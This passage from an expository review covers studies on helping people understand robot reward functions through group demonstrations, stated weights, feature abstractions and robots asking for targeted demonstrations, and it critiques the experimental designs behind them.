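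It is less clear that the program worked out what people believed. In a preliminary study, the researchers described each robot's objectives to 33 people, and the program tried to identify the matching policy from 12 quiz answers. With the rescue robot, it chose the right policy for 12 people and, for another seven, one that takes the same action in about 96% of states. With the navigation robot, those counts were two and 12. But participants answered only half of the navigation questions in line with the description they had read, so some of the program's apparent errors may have been accurate estimates of what people believed after misunderstanding the description.

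### Teaching a group with different beliefs

An emergency team might have to learn about a new robot together, with no time for separate lessons. Jayaraman, Simmons and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Robot Minds*, imagine a robot that fetches supplies for people building shelters after an earthquake. The robot's reward is like the delivery robot's, with rubble in place of mud. Everyone sees the same demonstrations and takes the same tests, but some learn more than others.

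Jayaraman and colleagues extended Lee's particle filter to groups. Their program keeps a separate set of possible beliefs for each person and two for the team. The "common" belief is meant to represent what everyone believes, and the program updates it by multiplying the likelihoods from all the members' answers. The "joint" belief represents what at least one member believes, so the program uses the highest likelihood from any one member's answers.

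Suppose three people are learning about the delivery robot, and the program considers it equally likely that each of them thinks mud is as bad as one, three or five steps. In a test with a wider mud patch, two people correctly predict that the robot will drive through, and the third predicts a four-step detour. With the likelihoods from Lee's filter, the program's estimates become:

| Whose belief | Mud = 1 step | Mud = 3 steps | Mud = 5 steps |
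|---|---|---|---|
| Each person who was right | 34% | 34% | 31% |
| The person who was wrong | 16% | 39% | 45% |
| Common belief | 18% | 42% | 40% |
| Joint belief | 33% | 33% | 33% |

The wrong answer pulls the common belief toward a higher penalty, even though two of the three people were right. The joint belief doesn't change, because each of the three values fits at least one person's answer. A program that uses the joint belief therefore accounts for a wider range of expectations, and in the simulations it chose the most informative demonstrations.

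When the members' answers conflict so much that no belief fits all of them, the program estimates the common belief by leaving out the people who disagree with the majority. This could exclude the person who needs the most help, although the lesson doesn't move on to a new tradeoff until everyone has learned the current one.

### Which strategy suited which group

Jayaraman and colleagues compared four ways for a program to choose demonstrations for a group, based on the beliefs of the member who knew the least, the beliefs of the member who knew the most, the common belief or the joint belief. As a baseline, the program taught each member separately.

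They tested these strategies on 300 simulated teams of three. Each learner was either a novice or proficient. Proficient learners shifted more of their belief toward rewards that fit a demonstration, and all learners improved with feedback. The researchers used data from people in one of Lee's studies to estimate how fast each type learned.

Teaching three people as a group took the teacher an average of 7.7 rounds of demonstrations, tests and feedback, compared with 17.1 to teach them separately. But separate lessons averaged only 5.7 rounds per person, so each learner went through more rounds in a group. Learners' knowledge did not differ significantly between the two methods. After group lessons, an average of 64% of a learner's belief was in rewards that would produce the robot's behavior, compared with 59% after separate lessons.

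None of the four group strategies was significantly faster (p = .74) or led to significantly more knowledge overall (p = .16). However, the best strategy for knowledge depended on the team's makeup (p = .02). All-novice teams learned more when the program focused on one member's beliefs, and all-proficient teams learned more when it used the common or joint belief. Mixed teams tended to follow the pattern of whichever type was in the majority, but this tendency was not significant.

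The size of the steps may explain part of this. Demonstrations based on the joint belief conveyed the most information, and those based on the most knowledgeable member conveyed the least. Novices may have been unable to follow the larger steps, much as some of Lee's participants seemed to struggle when belief-based lessons began with demanding runs. Jayaraman and colleagues recommend estimating people's proficiency during the lesson and switching strategies when necessary, but did not test a program that does this.

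The simulated learners were also easier to teach than people would be. They updated their beliefs with almost the same particle filter that the program used to model them, so the program never had to teach someone who copied earlier runs or miscounted steps. In *Adaptive group machine teaching for human group inverse reinforcement learning*, Jayaraman, Steinfeld and colleagues (2023) planned an online experiment with people, but it was still future work in the 2024 paper. The simulated team members also couldn't talk to one another, while in a real team, someone who understood why the robot drove through the mud could explain it to a teammate who had expected a detour.

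## Showing behavior compared with stating the reward

The delivery robot's designers could skip the lesson and tell people that mud has a weight of −3, recharging +3.5 and each step −1. That takes one line and is more exact than anything people could infer from a few runs. Even after both mud runs, an ideal IRL learner knows only that mud is as bad as two to four steps. Words can also teach better than examples in other settings, and *Show or tell?* (Sumers, Ho and colleagues, 2023) explores when and why.

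But someone who knows the weights still has to work out a path from them by thinking of the sensible routes, counting the mud and steps on each, and comparing the totals. A demonstration spares them this work, though only for one map. Two groups of researchers have compared stated weights with demonstrations and reached opposite conclusions.

### An experiment that favored stated weights

In *Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration* (2021), Lindsay Sanneman and Julie Shah of MIT described a planned experiment. They recognized that people might fail to turn weights into a plan, and predicted that demonstrations would work better in complex domains.

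Sanneman and Shah (2022), in *An Empirical Study of Reward Explanations With Human-Robot Interaction Applications*, found that stating the reward directly worked well however many features it had. People understood rewards with more features less well and found them more work. Workload was also higher when people received full or nearly full information about the reward. According to Lee, the experiment used two domains, one of them a grid world, and stated weights gave the best results in both. The demonstrations came from a method called Highlights, which shows the agent in states where its best and worst actions differ most in expected reward. Highlights doesn't model the learner's beliefs, test the learner or correct mistakes, so it was a weaker comparison than a closed-loop lesson would have been.

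The way Sanneman and Shah measured understanding may also have favored stated weights. Two of the four measures in their plan ask about the weights themselves, and someone who has just read them can answer without predicting any behavior. Sanneman (2023), in *Transparent Value Alignment*, analyzed four such measures and found that they reflect two separate things, so a person can do well on one and badly on the other. The first is how closely the person's idea of the features and weights matches the agent's, and the second is how closely the behavior they expect matches the agent's behavior.

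### An experiment that favored lessons

Lee compared stating the reward weights with teaching them through the closed-loop lessons from the earlier three-group study, using the same delivery and skateboard games. One group saw the weights as numbers and as a bar chart, another took the lessons, and a third got both. People shown the weights could see them on every later page, including during the final tests, so they didn't have to remember them.

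| What people received | Regret, delivery | Regret, skateboard | Regret, both games | Own rating of understanding (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights only | 0.25 | 1.07 | 0.66 | 4.21 |
| Closed-loop lesson only | 0.16 | 0.33 | 0.24 | 3.65 |
| Both | 0.12 | 0.32 | 0.22 | 4.19 |

Across both games, each group that took the lesson had significantly lower regret than the group given only the weights (p < .001). In the delivery game alone, regret was significantly lower than in the weights-only group for the lesson with weights (p = .005) but not for the lesson without them (p = .08). The work later appeared in a journal as *Improving the Transparency of Robot Policies Using Demonstrations and Reward Communication* (Lee, Simmons and Admoni, 2025).

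Adding the exact weights to the lesson reduced regret only from 0.24 to 0.22, and the difference was not significant. People's remaining mistakes probably came more from trouble finding and comparing routes than from wrong ideas about the weights, which the exact numbers should have corrected.

People who had the weights as well as the demonstrations did rate each demonstration or test as improving their understanding more (3.77 out of 5, compared with 3.23), and they reported paying more attention. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* describes a separate experiment in which 124 people learned about an agent that played a simple strategy game. Some saw saliency maps, which highlight what most influences the agent's decisions, and some saw bars showing the agent's predicted future rewards of each type. Only people who saw both did significantly better than a control group on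 measures of understanding.

### Reused participants and missing practice

Lee's thesis describes 204 people randomly assigned to three groups of 68. However, its tables for this experiment and the earlier one have a single column for the closed-loop lesson. The figures in that column match the averages reported for both experiments on regret and on ratings of attention, usability and understanding. Two separate groups of 68 would almost certainly have differed somewhere, so Lee evidently reused the earlier closed-loop participants.

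If so, only 136 people were new, and people weren't randomly assigned to the lesson without weights, because the researchers had run that group first. This weakens the comparison between the lesson alone and the weights alone, but not the one between the weights alone and the weights with a lesson, because nothing suggests that Lee reused either of those groups. The difference between those two groups was just as large, so there is still good evidence that people predict better if they get a lesson as well as the weights.

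It is less clear whether seeing the robot's behavior caused the difference. People given only the weights just read a page of information and answered a few rating questions before the final tests. They had never traced a path or found out whether they were right, while people in the other groups had done both repeatedly.

The open-loop group from the earlier study allows a partial check, because those people watched demonstrations but also had no practice. Their regret was 0.21 in the delivery game and 0.62 in the skateboard game, compared with 0.25 and 1.07 for people given only the weights. Watching the robot seems to have helped in the skateboard game and to have made little difference in the delivery game. Lee doesn't report a statistical test of this comparison, and the groups came from different studies.

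A better experiment would give some people the weights and practice tests but no demonstrations. Showing the correct path after a mistake is itself a demonstration, so researchers could instead tell people how many points their path had lost and let them try again.

### Feeling sure and being right

People with only the weights were most confident in the skateboard game, where they did worst. They rated their understanding at 4.28, compared with 4.15 in the delivery game, although their regret was about four times as high. They also found their explanation easier to use than people with lessons found theirs (3.69 out of 5 in the skateboard game, compared with 2.82 for the lesson alone).

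These people gave their ratings before the final tests, so they had not had a chance to discover their mistakes. They may also have been right that they understood the reward in one sense, since they could see all three weights, but they may not have realized how much work remained until they had to draw a path. A couple of them later asked for examples, and one suggested "an example puzzle with optimal moves demonstrated".

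People who had both the weights and a lesson were about as confident as people who had only the weights, but they predicted the robot's behavior much better. A designer therefore can't tell from confidence ratings who needs more teaching. Lee points out that people who feel they already understand may stop learning early, and recommends testing them before the lesson ends.

### Why the skateboard game was harder

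Both games had three reward features, so the number of features can't explain the difference between them. Lee suggests several other reasons. In the delivery game, people can mostly plan one obstacle at a time. When the robot reaches mud, they only need to compare crossing it with going around it. In the skateboard game, they have to consider the whole trip before the first move.

In that game, a step loses 1 point on foot and 0.175 on the skateboard. The table shows three trips and leaves out the third feature, a marked path that gives back some points. The skateboard is three steps away in each trip.

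| Steps straight to the goal | Steps from the skateboard to the goal | Reward for walking | Reward for fetching the skateboard | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 5 | −6 | −3.875 | Fetch it |
| 4 | 5 | −4 | −3.875 | Fetch it |
| 4 | 7 | −4 | −4.225 | Walk |

Neither the distance to the skateboard nor the distance to the goal is enough alone to predict the robot's choice. The skateboard's value depends on how far the robot will ride it, so the features interact. The last two choices are also very close, with differences of 0.125 and 0.225 points. By contrast, the delivery game's weights are whole or half numbers, so two routes either tie or differ by at least half a point.

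A mistake on a close choice loses very little, so close choices can't explain the high regret of people who had only the weights, although they do make the optimal path harder to find. Before scaling, these people's average regret in the skateboard game was about 1.5 points per test. Walking on the first trip in the table would lose 2.125 points, so their regret was the same as making that mistake in about seven of every ten tests. They must often have missed much better routes, which fits the idea that they had trouble planning the whole trip.

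The skateboard game also had a larger grid than the delivery game, with 24 squares rather than 10, and its lesson was twice as long. The lesson's advantage over the weights alone may have been larger in the skateboard game partly because people got more teaching.

The lesson's advantage was about eight times as large in the skateboard game as in the delivery game when measured in regret, but only a little over twice as large when measured in wasted steps (1.0 per test compared with 0.4). People who took the lesson wasted fewer steps in the skateboard game, the equivalent of 0.45 per test compared with 0.75 in the delivery game. The skateboard game was clearly harder to work out from the numbers alone, and people rated it harder to learn, but a long enough lesson seems to have made up for much of that difficulty.

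### Rewards with many features

Lee expects demonstrations to help most when a reward has many features that interact and involve subtle tradeoffs. The experiment supports this for interactions, but neither game had more than three features. Sanneman and Shah varied the number of features and found that stated weights still worked well with more of them.

Some evidence suggests that a long list of weights is hard to use even when people don't have to plan. Lee describes a study in which people saw how a formula calculated apartment prices from eight features. They were worse at working out the formula's predictions than people in the other main groups, including those who saw a formula with only two features. The researchers suspected information overload. To predict what a robot that weighs eight features will do, people would have to do a similar calculation for every route they considered.

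Demonstrations also become less convenient as the number of features grows. If every other feature is weighed against steps, a reward with eight features has seven tradeoffs to teach instead of two. The delivery lesson had a median of 11 demonstrations and tests, so at the same pace seven tradeoffs would take about 40. The actual number may be higher, since this estimate ignores interactions between features, or lower if one run can teach several tradeoffs without confusing people.

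A designer could instead teach a simpler version of the reward. Suppose the delivery robot loses 3 points in mud, 2.6 in sand and 1.8 in gravel. A lesson could group these as "rough ground", where the robot loses about 2.5 points. People would correctly expect a two-step detour around mud or sand. They would wrongly expect one around gravel, which the robot drives through, but the regret from that mistake is only 0.2 points. In Sanneman and Shah's experiment, such groupings, called abstractions, helped people understand the reward better than every other approach except stating it directly. They also reduced workload when the rewards were complex.

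Sanneman, Tucker and Shah (2023), in *An Information Bottleneck Characterization of the Understanding-Workload Tradeoff in Human-Centered Explainable AI*, describe a way for a program to choose the groups. It looks for groups that maximize

I(Y; Z) − β I(X; Z)

Here X is the original features, Z is the group a situation falls into, and Y is the situation's reward. I(Y; Z) measures how many bits of information the group gives about the reward, and I(X; Z) measures how many bits of detail about the features it keeps. The number β sets how heavily the program penalizes detail. As β rises, the program merges features with similar rewards, and the explanation becomes simpler but less accurate.

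Sanneman and colleagues tested the resulting explanations in a grid-navigation task and a task about collecting colored samples. In both tasks, an explanation's level of detail was related to how much work people found it to be, and its error in predicting the reward was related to how well they understood the features. The error was also related to how well people understood the agent's policy in the grid task, but not in the color task, where the explanations were harder to display. A good grouping can therefore fail to help people predict behavior if the display is confusing.

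Lee proposes combining the two approaches by grouping the features first and then choosing demonstrations that teach both the groups and their weights. Nobody has reported testing such lessons. Sanneman stresses that the groups would also need to suit the user. A pedestrian might need only the group "rough ground", while an engineer choosing tires would need to know about the gravel.

### What people correct after being shown or told

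In *Robots That Know What to Ask*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) study people who guide a robot arm by hand to teach it to carry a mug of coffee. A person concentrating on keeping the mug upright may pay little attention to how close it passes to a laptop. The robot then can't determine whether the person doesn't care about the laptop or just wasn't thinking about it.

Merker and colleagues model the probability that a person demonstrates a path as proportional to

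exp(Σ βᵢ θᵢ φᵢ)

where φᵢ is the amount of feature i in the path, θᵢ is how much the person values it, and βᵢ is how carefully they attended to it. (This β is unrelated to the one in the previous formula.) If either θᵢ or βᵢ is zero, the feature drops out, so both explanations predict the same behavior. The program looks for features that vary unusually widely between demonstrations, because people tend to keep a feature steady when they are attending to it. It then tells the person which feature it is unsure about and asks for new demonstrations that focus on it.

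In the experiment, 12 people taught a real robot arm under three conditions. They knew that the mug should stay upright, close to the table, and away from the laptop and people. The robot either asked for demonstrations without giving guidance, first carried out one path based on what it had learned, or named the feature it was unsure about. Each person gave three demonstrations for each of two tasks under every condition. The researchers measured how much these demonstrations improved the reward the robot learned, on a scale where 1 is the full range of rewards across the test paths.

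| Before asking for demonstrations, the robot | Change in reward | Workload score | People who preferred it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave no guidance | −0.018 | 28.1 | 2 |
| Showed one path | −0.016 | 28.3 | 5 |
| Named the feature | +0.021 | 25.6 | 5 |

Naming the feature was significantly better than either alternative (p < .001), but by only about 2% of the scale. Workload and preferences did not differ significantly. People who had watched the robot's path often misidentified the feature the robot had got wrong, understandably, since a single path shows all four features at once.

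However, much of the benefit came from how the robot processed the demonstrations. After naming a feature, the robot had good reason to assume that the person was concentrating on it, so it gave the other features less weight. It did not make this assumption in the other two conditions. When the researchers switched the assumption off, the change after naming the feature was −0.017, about the same as in the other conditions. When they switched it on in all three conditions, the differences between them were no longer significant (p ≥ .183).

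After the explanation, most people reported focusing on the named feature, and their demonstrations varied more on the other features. But the robot had not shown how it currently handled the named feature. Some people took "distance to the laptop" as a request to show a safe working distance and brought the mug closer than before, while others moved it as far away as they could. The mug's average distance from the laptop barely changed.

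The explanation also named the right feature every time, because the researchers had chosen it in advance. The experiment therefore tested how people respond to a correct explanation, not whether the program could find the right feature from their demonstrations. In simulations where the program had to find the feature itself, it generally recovered the reward faster than a program that asked about random features.

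Merker and colleagues suggest pairing the name of the feature with a picture of the intended behavior. Suppose the delivery robot has learned a mud weight of −1 instead of −3. An owner who hears only that the robot is unsure about mud might guide it around every patch, including the wide ones, and teach it too high a penalty. If the robot also shows that it would drive through both the small patch and the wider one, the owner can see that only the choice to drive through the small patch needs correcting.
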